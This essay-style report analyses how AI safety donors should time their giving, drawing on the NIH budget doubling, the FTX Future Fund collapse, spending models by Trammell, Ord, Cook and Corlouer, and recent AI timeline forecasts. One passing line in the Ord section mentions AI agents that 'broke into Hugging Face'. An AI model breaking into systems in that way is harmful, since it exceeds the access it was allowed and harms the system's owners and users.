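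Whether a grantmaker should examine grants thoroughly or quickly depends on what happens to the money they don't have time to give. Suppose that in a year a grantmaker can examine either ten grants of $1 million thoroughly or twenty quickly. Each dollar does one unit of good after a thorough examination and 0.8 after a quick one. The quick approach does 16 million units of good, while the thorough approach does 10 million and leaves $10 million unspent. If a colleague can give that money away next year and do more than 0.6 units of good per dollar, the thorough approach is better. If everyone is just as busy next year, the unspent money accumulates and the quick approach is better.

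Conditional grants let a funder approve money quickly and decide later whether to release all of it. Coefficient approved Resolution's grant in six weeks, but made $52 million of it conditional on hiring and computing needs. These conditions protect the money only if someone at Coefficient later takes the time to check them and is willing to refuse payment.

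## What happened when research fields received money suddenly?

Between 1998 and 2003, the American government doubled the yearly budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Then the growth stopped almost at once. The agency records who applies for its grants and who wins them, so the episode is a good test of the claim that a research field wastes money when it grows too fast.

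### Where the NIH money went

Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) report in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the budget rose 76% in five years after adjusting for consumer prices, compared with 40% in the whole decade before. Adjusted with a price index for biomedical research instead, the rise was 66%. These figures imply that laboratories' costs rose only about 6% more than consumer prices, so higher prices absorbed a fairly small part of the money, if the biomedical index is reliable.

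The NIH put more of the increase into larger grants than into extra ones. Between 1997 and 2003, the average new award grew by 59%, from about $217,000 to $345,000, while the number of new awards grew by 30%. Laboratories also hired more postdocs, who have a doctorate but no permanent post and do much of the hands-on work. As the budget doubled, the number of postdocs in the biological sciences rose 18%, and the number of senior life-science faculty rose 13%. Much of the growth in postdocs came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad. The money did increase the supply of researchers, but far more slowly than the budget grew.

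It is hard to tell whether the doubling produced more science. American biomedical publications kept growing at a steady rate, and the life sciences' share of American scientific articles didn't rise even though their share of the research budget did. But a laboratory with a bigger grant may run a better experiment instead of writing more papers, and nobody knows how many papers would have appeared without the doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen say only that the data are consistent with the idea that slower budget growth would have achieved more.

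### When the growth stopped

From 2004 the NIH budget grew by 3%, then 2.2%, then not at all. By 2007 rising research costs had cut its purchasing power by about 11%. The table shows what happened to applications for the NIH's standard grants to individual scientists and their teams.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from first-time applicants | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
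| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from previously funded scientists | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

In 2006 the NIH had about twice as much money as in 1998, before adjusting for inflation, but it made 4% fewer of these awards. Each award was larger, and there were 43% more applications. Part of that increase came from scientists sending in more proposals because their odds had worsened. There were 1.7 submissions for every new award in 2003 and 2.1 by 2007. Writing and reviewing all those proposals left less time for research.

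A funder can cause a crash like this without cutting its budget. Suppose it makes four-year grants and its budget grows 15% a year, doubling in five years. If the budget then stays level, the only money for new grants comes from the oldest grants ending, and the funder made those when its budget was much smaller. In the first year of level funding, it has about a third less for new grants than the year before.

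Trainees have a similar problem. Freeman and Van Reenen borrow a model that economists use for factories, in which this year's researchers are last year's, minus those who leave, plus newcomers. A field of 1,000 researchers that loses 5% a year needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 in five years, it needs 250 in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that, it needs only 100 a year to stay at 2,000. Places for newcomers therefore fall by about two-thirds, just as the largest cohorts finish their training.

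People who had trained while the NIH's budget was doubling competed for jobs after funding tightened. Young biologists' prospects had already been getting worse for decades, and the doubling did little to help. The average age at which a scientist won a first standard grant rose from 35 in 1970 to nearly 43 in 2005.

The economists Freeman and Van Reenen conclude that governments should expand research gradually, because disruption rises faster than the size of the change. If disruption equals the square of the number of researchers added in a year, adding 100 at once causes 10,000 units of disruption, while adding 20 a year for five years causes 2,000. This strongly favors gradual growth if research is equally useful whenever it happens. But over those five years the fast route provides 500 researcher-years and the slow one 300, so a donor who expects the decisive AI systems within five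 years may reasonably accept the disruption. Freeman and Van Reenen also acknowledge that sharp increases are sometimes better in their shorter account, *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology.

### Higher pay

In the short run the number of qualified people is roughly fixed, so employers with new money bid against one another for the same staff. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this with survey data on the pay of American scientists. Federal research spending raised their pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who do defence-related work. Postrel notes in *Rerouting the pork barrel* that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such rises. That contrast makes it more likely that government money caused the rises.

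Goolsbee calculates that, because public funding raises researchers' pay, the usual estimates of how much research it produces may be 30% to 50% too high. A programme credited with $100 million worth of extra research would then have produced only $67 million to $77 million worth. Higher pay also raises costs for employers who get no public money, so some of the new research displaces theirs.

This is a much larger loss than the 6% rise in relative prices during the NIH doubling. One likely reason is that American defence laboratories often hire only citizens, while biomedical laboratories could recruit postdocs worldwide. Goolsbee's figure is therefore better evidence about fields closed to outsiders than about research in general. Even there, at least two-thirds of the expected research happened.

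### The price of changing subject

A growing field can also attract established researchers from neighbouring subjects. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates what that costs by studying how scientists respond when the NIH calls for proposals on a particular topic, with roughly $2–3 million set aside for each call. Myers used software to compare the calls with scientists' earlier publications and measure how far each scientist would have to move from their previous work. He then used data on who applied, and for how much money, to estimate what scientists would accept as compensation for changing topics.

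Most scientists would change their research direction very little for more money. The early abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reports that the NIH had to offer a scientist about four times as much money in expectation, or an extra $1 million a year, to shift their direction by one standard deviation. Myers's examples show how small that shift is. For a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine on the same animals and testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV.

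In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary of the work, Myers (2019) estimates that a 30% change in research direction costs about $4 million. He also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to what the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years, so the money had mostly bought a temporary change in the scientists' work.

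Bringing in outsiders may also lower the quality of research. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) finds that researchers' work has less impact when they change direction, and that larger moves bring lower rates of publication. The pattern held across fields and career stages, and among people who switched because of the Covid-19 pandemic. That last result is discouraging for AI safety, because the pandemic, like a sudden worry about AI, gave many able people a good reason to change topics.

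The published version of Myers's paper gives more reason for optimism. Targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, whose extra output may have outweighed the extra cost. A funder that pays scientists well to change subject may therefore get better applicants.

### Money for proposals already written

The clearest evidence of gains from extra research money also comes from the NIH. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses the way the agency awards grants. Reviewers score the applications, and each institute funds them in rank order until its budget runs out. Near that cut-off, chance largely decides which research areas get more money. An area with ten applications close to the line would win about five grants on average, but might win seven.

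The economists treated these windfalls as nearly random and counted the related patents that companies later took out. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents. The count includes patents that don't cite the publicly funded work, so if companies had simply cut their own research in response, the effect should have been about zero. Half of the patents that resulted from NIH money concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for.

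The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.3 patents, though a simpler analysis without the windfalls gives similar results with much less uncertainty. The central estimate implies that 1% more money brings 0.44% more patents. If that held at every level of spending, which the study doesn't show, the exponent *e* that describes how fast the value of the next dollar falls would be 0.56. A sixfold rise in spending would then leave the next dollar with about 37% of its earlier value. The interval allows for almost any exponent between 0.1 and 1, and patents are only a rough measure of benefits. Still, 0.56 is one of the few estimates from a real research field, and it is toward the low end of the range under debate, where the value of the next dollar falls more slowly.

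In a check on the method, better-ranked grants did not produce significantly more publications or patents than worse-ranked ones among the 8,704 funded grants within 25 places of the cut-off. If experienced expert reviewers can't rank proposals that finely, the first project below a small funder's cut-off may well be about as good as the last one it funded.

But the windfalls went to scientists who had already written their proposals and mostly had laboratories. Nobody had to found an organisation, train newcomers or persuade researchers to change topics. The study therefore supports funding good AI safety proposals that narrowly missed out, such as the 58 that reviewers for grantmaking.ai endorsed but couldn't fund. It offers much less support for tripling the field's budget in a year.

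### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety has had one sudden boom and bust in funding. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year. Its open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and it gave about a hundred outsiders budgets to recommend grants from. By the end of June, the fund had reported 262 grants and investments worth $132 million across all its causes.

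AI safety's $32 million was about 70% of what Open Philanthropy spent on the field the following year. Applicants clearly responded fast, but the fund didn't last long enough for anyone to find out whether the money was well spent. Most research that began that spring would have produced few results by autumn.

In November FTX went bankrupt. The fund's staff resigned the day before the filing and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised. People who had hired staff or left jobs because they had been promised a grant had to find another funder within weeks.

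Grantees that the fund had already paid could have to return the money, even if they had spent it on salaries, because a bankrupt company's administrators can often recover gifts it made before it failed. The Alignment Research Center, a small research group, decided to return its $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, eventually agreed to repay about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The NIH squeeze was harsh, but it did not require biologists to return their 2002 grants.

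Open Philanthropy limited the damage by inviting applications from stranded grantees, but it also paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out how much to raise its standard for grants. Its resources had shrunk because Moskovitz's fortune fell when the share price of Facebook's parent company dropped by nearly two-thirds in 2022. One of the field's two largest sources of money had failed and the other had shrunk in the same year, for mostly separate reasons. If AI companies' shares fell, today's donors could suffer losses that are more closely linked.

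### Where AI safety is different

Training people can take much less time in AI safety than in biomedicine. A biologist may wait until 43 for a first standard grant, while a good programmer can go through a programme like MATS and start work in the field within a year. So the biomedical comparison fits AI safety's managers and mentors better than its junior staff.

AI safety researchers can also spend much of their money on computing power, which had no real counterpart in the NIH doubling. A laboratory that rents ten times as many chips doesn't need ten times as many supervisors. It rents too few to raise the world price, and if its funding falls, it can stop renting, which is easier and kinder than dismissing people. If half of a research group's new money goes on computing, the argument from adjustment costs applies mainly to the other half.

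The argument that new funding bids up pay is weaker when safety research can recruit engineers from industry. Goolsbee studied government spending, which funded a large enough share of all research that it could move the whole market for physicists. AI companies set the pay of machine-learning engineers, and philanthropists employ too few of them to change it. Each engineer is expensive, but hiring the hundredth shouldn't cost a donor much more than hiring the tenth. New money can still easily bid up the pay of the few people with years of experience in safety research.

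Changing fields should also cost less here than in Myers's study, at least for people who already work on AI. Biologists who switch stand to lose years of specialised knowledge and the use of pieces of equipment that often cost more than $100,000 each. An engineer who has trained language models can start studying what goes on inside them with much the same tools. The move is much larger for mathematicians or economists, and a funder should expect to pay for a year or two of mediocre work first.

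An engineer who loses a job in AI safety when funding stops can usually find a better-paid one at an AI company, so the loss hurts them less than it hurt a biologist in 2006. But the field may lose that person for good, and the company may have them work on making AI more powerful.

Despite these differences, it is still risky to promise long-term jobs on short-term money. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a "stabilization" payment to each research grant, which the institution would hold until funding levels off. A donor to AI safety could similarly give a new organisation a year's budget as a reserve. This would add a third to the cost of a three-year grant and fund no research until the organisation needed it, which is expensive insurance if the next three years matter most. The reserve should also come from a different donor than the running costs. When FTX collapsed, a charity that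 had saved its FTX money as a reserve could have lost that reserve along with its future funding.

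## Is a dollar worth more now or later?

A donor who has found a good grant can still invest the money and give it later. Waiting does more good only if

growth × chance of being in time × later effectiveness > 1

Growth is how much each dollar becomes by the later date. The donor is in time if, when the money goes out, people can still affect how AI turns out. Later effectiveness is the good a dollar does at that date if the donor is in time, divided by the good a dollar does today.

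The table works through a wait of two years with invented numbers.

| Assumption | Calculation | Value of waiting (giving now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The money grows 10% a year | 1.1 × 1.1 | 1.21 |
| There is also a 20% chance of being too late | 1.21 × 0.8 | 0.97 |
| New donors also halve the value of a dollar | 0.97 × 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Instead of new donors, cheap AI labour makes a dollar buy five times as much | 0.97 × 5 | 4.8 |
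| New donors and cheap AI labour both arrive | 0.97 × 0.5 × 5 | 2.4 |

Whether to give now or wait depends mostly on how much good a dollar will do later. Over two years, growth of 0% to 30% a year multiplies the money by 1 to 1.7, and a 10% to 50% chance of being too late multiplies its value by 0.9 to 0.5. Guesses about a dollar's later effectiveness vary more, from 0.5 to 5 times today's. With the table's growth rate and its 20% chance of being too late, waiting is better if a dollar will do just 4% more good in two years than it does today.

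A donor can prefer waiting without being confident about AI labour. If new donors will halve the value of a dollar whatever happens, waiting is still the better bet when the chance of the fivefold gain from AI labour is above about 27%. So, all else equal, a donor who puts that chance at 20% should give now, while one who puts it at 35% should wait.

The inputs also depend on each other, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose a donor holds shares in AI companies and thinks two futures equally likely. In one, AI advances fast, the shares quadruple, and the donor is too late. In the other, AI advances slowly, the shares keep their original value, and the donor is in time. Waiting is worth 0 in the first future and 1 in the second, or 0.5 on average. Multiplying the average growth of 2.5 by the 50% chance of being in time gives 1.25, which wrongly favours waiting. A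 donor should calculate the whole product for each future and then take the average.

### Trammell's case for waiting

Growth matters much more over a century than over two years. In a podcast interview by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) on "patient philanthropy", the economist Philip Trammell argues for waiting a century to give. The American stock market has returned over 7% a year on average for the past hundred years. At about that rate money doubles every decade, so a fund grows roughly a thousandfold in a century. Giving now is therefore better only if a dollar spent today does more than roughly a thousand times as much good as a dollar spent in a century.

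Trammell has two other arguments for waiting to give. The first is that people learn how to do good, so a later donor will choose better. A donor 200 years ago couldn't have paid for bed nets against malaria, because nobody knew they would help. The second is that the present is unlikely to be the moment when money can achieve the most, just as the person in need whom you happen to pass on the street is unlikely to be the one your money would help most.

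He also thinks the distant future is cheap, because most people care little about it. A hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% of the price of buying it outright. Someone who buys the land and sells the lease therefore gets the use of the land after those hundred years for about 10% of the price.

The objections are about whether the money survives and stays useful. A war or a financial collapse could destroy the fund. Later trustees could use it for their own purposes, or faithfully follow a founder whose values were badly mistaken. Humanity could become so rich that the gift no longer matters, or go extinct. Each of these would lower at least one of the three factors in the rule.

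For AI safety, the argument that the present is probably not special is the weakest of Trammell's three. It is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing about the present, but a donor who expects transformative AI within a decade or two has specific evidence that the present is unusual. Trammell allows for such exceptions. In March 2020 he thought patient philanthropists shouldn't spend on Covid-19, because most of its damage would come within a few years and governments were willing to pay to reduce it. He wanted them to save their money for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, which would include human extinction because it is permanent.

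Trammell also helped plan a fund of this kind, which aimed to raise $100 million. According to Inside Philanthropy (2021), he expected it to do the most good when need rose sharply or other funding fell. In AI safety, need and funding have both risen sharply, so even a donor who accepts his approach can't use it alone to decide whether to give now or later.

### How fast to spend

A donor can also spend part of a fund each year. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, uses a standard formula for the best rate:

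share of the fund to spend each year = *r* − (*r* − *d*)/*e*

Here *r* is the yearly return on investments and *e* is the exponent that describes how fast the value of the next dollar falls as spending rises. In Trammell's paper, *d* measures how much less someone cares about benefits a year later. For a donor who cares equally about all years, the yearly chance that it becomes too late replaces *d*.

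Suppose investments return 10% a year. If the yearly chance of being too late is 11%, or about 20% over two years, the donor should spend between 10.5% and 12% of the fund a year, whether *e* is 0.5, 1 or 2. If the yearly chance is 25%, the best rate is 17.5% at *e* = 2, 25% at *e* = 1 and 40% at *e* = 0.5. If the yearly chance is only 2%, the best rate is 2% at *e* = 1, but at *e* = 0.5 the formula gives a negative number, which means the donor always does better by waiting another year.

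So a donor's timelines affect the rate far more than any realistic difference in investment returns does. But in the formula, each year's spending produces its benefits in that same year. This fits a food charity better than research, whose results build up until somebody needs them.

Trammell mainly studies what happens when several funders with different degrees of patience support the same cause. In his simplest model, the less patient of two funders pays for everything up to some date, and the more patient one pays for everything after it. The impatient funder gains an advantage by moving first, because she can spend quickly knowing that the patient funder will pay for the later years.

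If impatient funders control most of the money, the early years already have plenty of funding and the later years have almost none. A law that forced a small, patient funder to spend a minimum share of its fund each year would then be nearly as bad, by that funder's own standards, as losing the whole fund.

Applied to AI safety, this means that a small donor should give in the years they think Coefficient Giving neglects most. A donor who expects transformative AI much later than Coefficient does should save, since Coefficient is spending heavily now, while one who expects it sooner should give everything now. However, this result assumes that money will be scarce in later years. If people made rich by AI companies are about to start donating, it won't be, and there is less reason to save.

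Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, questions whether donors need to do the saving themselves. He imagines giving $10 billion at once to poor people, who then put it into an index fund. A donor could similarly give a safety organisation a large sum without conditions and let it invest what it doesn't need yet. Knowing it had the money would help the organisation plan. But this only works for organisations that already exist, and much of the case for waiting is that better ones may come later.

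Trammell's argument is also easier to check for global poverty than for existential risk, because economists can track what it costs to help someone out of poverty. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that no simple model or empirical finding shows how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

### Ord on what to do early

The philosopher Toby Ord considers a slightly different question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014), asking which kinds of work are best done early. He starts with a reason to delay, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on making AI safe may learn that another danger was worse, that a different part of the problem mattered, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway.

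Four considerations favour acting early:

- A field that is heading in the wrong direction loses less if somebody corrects it soon. Ord calls this course setting.
- Lasting improvements to a person's skills or an organisation's efficiency pay off for longer if they come early.
- Some work increases the amount of work that people will do later. Ord thinks that an hour spent on building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours later on.
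- Some research has to happen in sequence, because each stage needs the results of the one before. Ord calls this serial depth.

He thinks specific research done too early could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He is least sure about the effect of serial depth, because examples from business suggest that a lead of a couple of years is usually enough.

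MATS, the training programme that grew out of Coefficient's $250,000 grant in 2019, is a good example of how the value of early funding can grow. If a donor had instead kept that sum in shares returning 10% a year, it would have been worth about $490,000 by 2026, enough to fund little more than one researcher for a year at $400,000 per person. But MATS is a famous success, and most student projects from 2019 did not grow in the same way.

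In 2014, Ord recommended more work on direction, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more direct research in the decades after that. He relied on surveys in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. The first decade ended in 2024, so even someone who still accepts those forecasts should now be moving towards direct research, and someone with shorter timelines should have moved already. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem than it was in 2014, because researchers can now study the agents that broke into Hugging Face instead of guessing what such agents might be like.

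Shorter timelines have also weakened growth as a reason to give early. If the decisive systems arrive in four years, a movement that grows 20% a year only about doubles in that time, and many of the people who join near the end will still be learning. Ord also warned that fast growth could dilute a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

His argument doesn't settle whether to hold money, because money is a flexible resource, and he says nearsightedness affects those least. A donor who keeps $1 million in the bank avoids betting on the wrong research agenda, but also doesn't use the money to train anyone.

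In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. This matters most for the field as a whole. Suppose the decisive systems are equally likely to arrive in 3 years or in 20. With diminishing returns, funders together do better by spending a large share now and saving a large share for later than by planning for only one date. A small donor needn't split a gift this way, and can do more by funding whichever period other funders are neglecting.

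### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to calculate a spending schedule for this field. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The paper models a single funder who controls all the money available for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well.

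Each year the funder divides its capital between research, influence and savings. Research means technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe models. Influence means some control over how AGI gets built, whether through personal contacts or through policy. Three quantities then change from year to year:

change in money = interest − spending on research − spending on influence

change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

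change in influence = (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × *c* − 25% of existing influence

The exponents and percentages are Cook and Corlouer's best guesses. Research loses 3% of its value a year as AI changes. Influence loses 25% a year, for example because the companies that listen to the funder fall behind their rivals. The factor *c*, which is how much influence a dollar buys, falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02, as more people compete to influence AI developers.

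With an exponent of 0.3, doubling a year's research spending yields only 23% more research that year. In the earlier formula for the value of the next dollar, *e* is 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence. Because these returns apply to each year separately, spending in bursts achieves much less in the model. Spending $100 million a year for ten years produces five times as much research as spending $1 billion in one year, before any loss of value.

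The funder's preparedness combines research and influence, and neither can fully replace the other. The probability of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so more work helps a lot in the middle but barely helps at either end. In the medium case, the probability of success is 10% if AGI arrives immediately.

The quantity to maximise is

sum over all years of: probability that AGI arrives that year × probability of success given preparedness that year × discount

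The discount is 2% a year and covers other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

Finding the best schedule is a problem in optimal control, the mathematics engineers use to plan a rocket's path. Under the best schedule, the funder can't gain by moving a dollar from one year to another or between research and influence. Cook and Corlouer express this condition as differential equations, with today's stocks as the starting point, and solve them on a computer. The method sometimes finds a schedule that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall.

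The table gives the approximate share of capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is how much better the best schedule does than spending 4% every year.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
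| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

(Cook and Corlouer's text isn't consistent about the hard cases. Elsewhere it gives 6% for 2040, and 6.5% or 9% for 2050.)

They conclude that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimate that funders actually spend at most 3%. When they varied nearly all the inputs at random, the best constant rate was 4% to 6%, so the evidence that funders were spending too slowly is stronger than the evidence that they should have spent several times as much.

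The hard cases vary so much because the curve is S-shaped. If the problem is hard and there is plenty of time, the funder should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AGI is close, the funder has no time to save.

### How much does timing matter?

In most cases, the best schedule is 5% to 15% better than spending only each year's investment returns. It is 15% to 50% better than a projection of what funders were doing, though in another version of the study that gain is 5% to 35%. These are relative gains, so a 15% improvement raises a 30% chance of success to 34.5%.

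That is much less than Ord's factor of ten. He compares particular kinds of work at good and bad times, while Cook and Corlouer compare whole programmes that spend something every year. A funder with a steady programme may lose little by spending somewhat too slowly, even if some individual grants come at very bad times.

The amount of money matters more than the schedule. With the central inputs to Cook and Corlouer's model, adding 10% ($400 million) to the starting capital raises the discounted probability of success from 31.7% to 33.2%. That is a gain of about one chance in 27 for each $1 billion. On Charles Jones's central curve, $1 billion lowers the risk by about one in nine million, an effect more than 300,000 times smaller. Neither figure comes from data on what research achieves. Cook and Corlouer's model is useful for seeing how timelines affect the best spending rate, but not for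 deciding whether the spending is worthwhile.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a separate model that also treats all donors as one. In this model, donors set their spending only once a decade, and money left over after AGI has some value. The results support the same general conclusion, that shorter timelines call for faster spending. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and donors spent a much larger share each decade. So the best spending rate depends a lot on whether money will still be useful after AGI. Cook later wrote that it probably won't be, and that this favours more aggressive giving.

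### Objections to the model

Trammell read the study quickly and thought its general approach was sound for a funder who controls the whole budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how the others will respond, which makes the problem a game like the one in Trammell's own paper. Cook replied that the people working on AI risk share a goal, so treating them as one funder probably works well enough. That answer was reasonable in 2022, when one or two funders dominated, but it is less convincing now that there are more than a dozen substantial funders who disagree about policy and about how close AGI is.

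Trammell also found mistakes that he thought made the model's numbers unreliable. One concerns the "fire alarm", an optional part of the model that adds a period just before AGI when the funder knows AGI is coming and can spend its savings quickly. The calculated value of spending in that period depended on whether the model measured money in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook pointed out that the main results assume no fire alarm and so don't contain this error. But he acknowledged that they would overstate the best spending rate if the last months before AGI offered many good opportunities, and he never computed corrected results for that case. This is a serious gap because the strongest argument for waiting today is about those months.

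Another commenter found the recommended rates hard to believe, because funders could reach them only by accepting much worse projects, which the commenter thought was a terrible idea. The model assumes there is always another project slightly less good than the last, but funders may run out of projects that do any good, and a reputation for wasting money could hurt the field. Funders in 2026 have found many projects they consider worthwhile, which partly answers this objection, but it is still unknown whether those projects reduce the risk.

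In an alternative version of the model, the funder builds up a stock of money, skills and trust, and decides when to convert it into direct work that soon loses its value. The heaviest spending then starts *after* the most likely year for AGI. This is the strangest result, and one commenter asked whether a result like that refutes the model.

Cook and Corlouer attribute this result to the stock growing faster than the probability of AGI falls. Suppose the chance that AGI arrives in a given year peaks at 5% and drops to 4.5% the year after, while the stock grows by 20%. AGI is 10% less likely to arrive in the later year, but the funder can do more by then. They also use a probability curve with a long tail, so AGI is more likely to come after the peak year than before it. This makes the result less absurd than it sounds. But it depends on the stock growing by at least 20% a year for a long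 time, and a donor who doubts that should spend earlier.

Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness is how it treats other people's research. If universities and AI companies will solve the problem anyway, it doesn't matter when the funder spends its money. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, which leaves out much of the case for policy work.

### What has changed since 2022

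Several of the inputs are now badly out of date. In late October 2022, Cook and Corlouer published an estimate that the effective altruism community, which supplied most of the money for this field, had about $32 billion and that at least $4 billion would go to AI risk. More than half of the $32 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company went bankrupt the following month.

Spending has changed even more. They estimated total spending up to 2022 at $198 million on research and $167 million on influence. Coefficient committed nearly that much in August 2026 alone. Its expected $1 billion for 2026 would be a quarter of the model's $4 billion in capital, well inside the recommended range. But nobody knows the right figure for capital today, because it depends on how much AI-company wealth its owners will eventually give. Funders may still be spending only a few per cent of capital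 a year if that wealth counts, or about as fast as the model recommends if it doesn't.

The timelines need updating too. A median of 2030 was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote and is now about four, so a donor who holds it has a shorter horizon than any case in their table, which favours faster spending. They also assumed that research wouldn't get cheaper over time, but AI systems that do research could make it cheaper, which would favour saving. The shorter horizon could easily raise the best spending rate by as much as cheaper research would lower it, and nobody seems to have rerun the model with both changes.

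### The argument from calendar time

Coefficient Giving believes that money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years, because organisations need time to expand, hire and make plans. It expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be ready to use them well.

A grant today can make later grants more useful. Suppose a donor gives a young organisation $5 million now, which does 5 million units of good directly. Because the organisation has hired managers and learned from its early mistakes, it can use another $20 million from other donors equally well in 2028. Without the first gift, those donors would have funded something half as good. The first gift therefore adds another 10 million units, for a total of 15 million, or 3 units per dollar. Under the rule, waiting now has to beat 3 units per dollar instead of 1.

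Coefficient doesn't quantify this effect, but other evidence suggests it is real. FAR.AI expected to need about a year to double its research staff, even with the money already promised. If an organisation can double once a year, starting with 15 people in 2026 gives it 60 by 2028, while waiting until 2028 to grow leaves it with 15 that year, however much money it receives. The history of the National Institutes of Health also supports starting early, because gradual growth is less disruptive than a sudden jump.

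The argument is strongest for new organisations and for training managers. It is weak for computing power, which a research group can rent within days, and for established groups that already have money for the next few years. It also assumes that the expected funding arrives. If it doesn't, organisations will have hired people they can't pay.

A donor may be able to get much of the benefit of giving now without paying immediately. An organisation needs to be confident that the money will come before it can hire, so a firm promise of three years' funding may be nearly as useful as cash, and the donor can keep the unpaid part invested. But the organisation has to believe the promise. After the collapse of FTX, a sensible director would want a binding contract, or at least the first year's money in the bank.

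### The newest dispute

In 2026 Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, revived the case for waiting in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson about early research. They think a philanthropist who expects transformative AI could plausibly multiply an investment by 10 to 100. They also argue that donors don't have to spend their money before AGI arrives, and should spend most of it during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve AI.

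According to Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Carol N argues for 30% to 50%, partly because other future donors also hold AI shares. If one donor's $1 billion grows tenfold, so does the others' money, and that donor's share of the total doesn't increase.

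How much this matters depends on the exponent *e*. If everyone's spending grows tenfold, including the donor's, the value of the next dollar falls by a factor of 10^*e*. At *e* = 1, the donor has ten times as much money but each dollar does a tenth as much good, so the total good is unchanged. At *e* = 0.5 the donor's money does about three times as much good as before, and at *e* = 2 it does only a tenth as much. MacAskill's high returns therefore give a donor good reason to wait only if that donor thinks opportunities run out slowly, or will earn much higher returns than other donors.

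They may also want different things. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* suggests that MacAskill cares more about steering towards the best possible future than about avoiding extinction. Someone with that aim may still have useful things to fund after AGI arrives, but for a donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe, the money may come too late. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in another comment, goes further and thinks that by then people will either have lost already or be winning, with plenty of money and little left for it to change.

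MacAskill agrees that some early spending is worthwhile. According to Carol N, he thinks the best grants now are often those that let donors give more, faster and more effectively when it matters most. Carol N replies that ordinary grants mostly do this already, because organisations grow and donors learn by giving. That seems right for a grant that lets a young research group hire its first managers, but it is much less true of one that pays an established group's computing bill.

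## How does fast AI progress change what money can buy?

The speed of AI progress affects both how much time there is for safety research to be useful and how soon AI systems can do it more cheaply than people. Much depends on when AI systems can do research by themselves, and forecasts for roughly that milestone differ by more than twenty years.

### When is the deadline?

The best-known forecasts of fast AI progress come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, gave Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" as mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. An AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, the group moved its forecasts only slightly earlier. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, put the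 chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%. He thought the 70% given by the group's model was too confident.

On 5 November, METR published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

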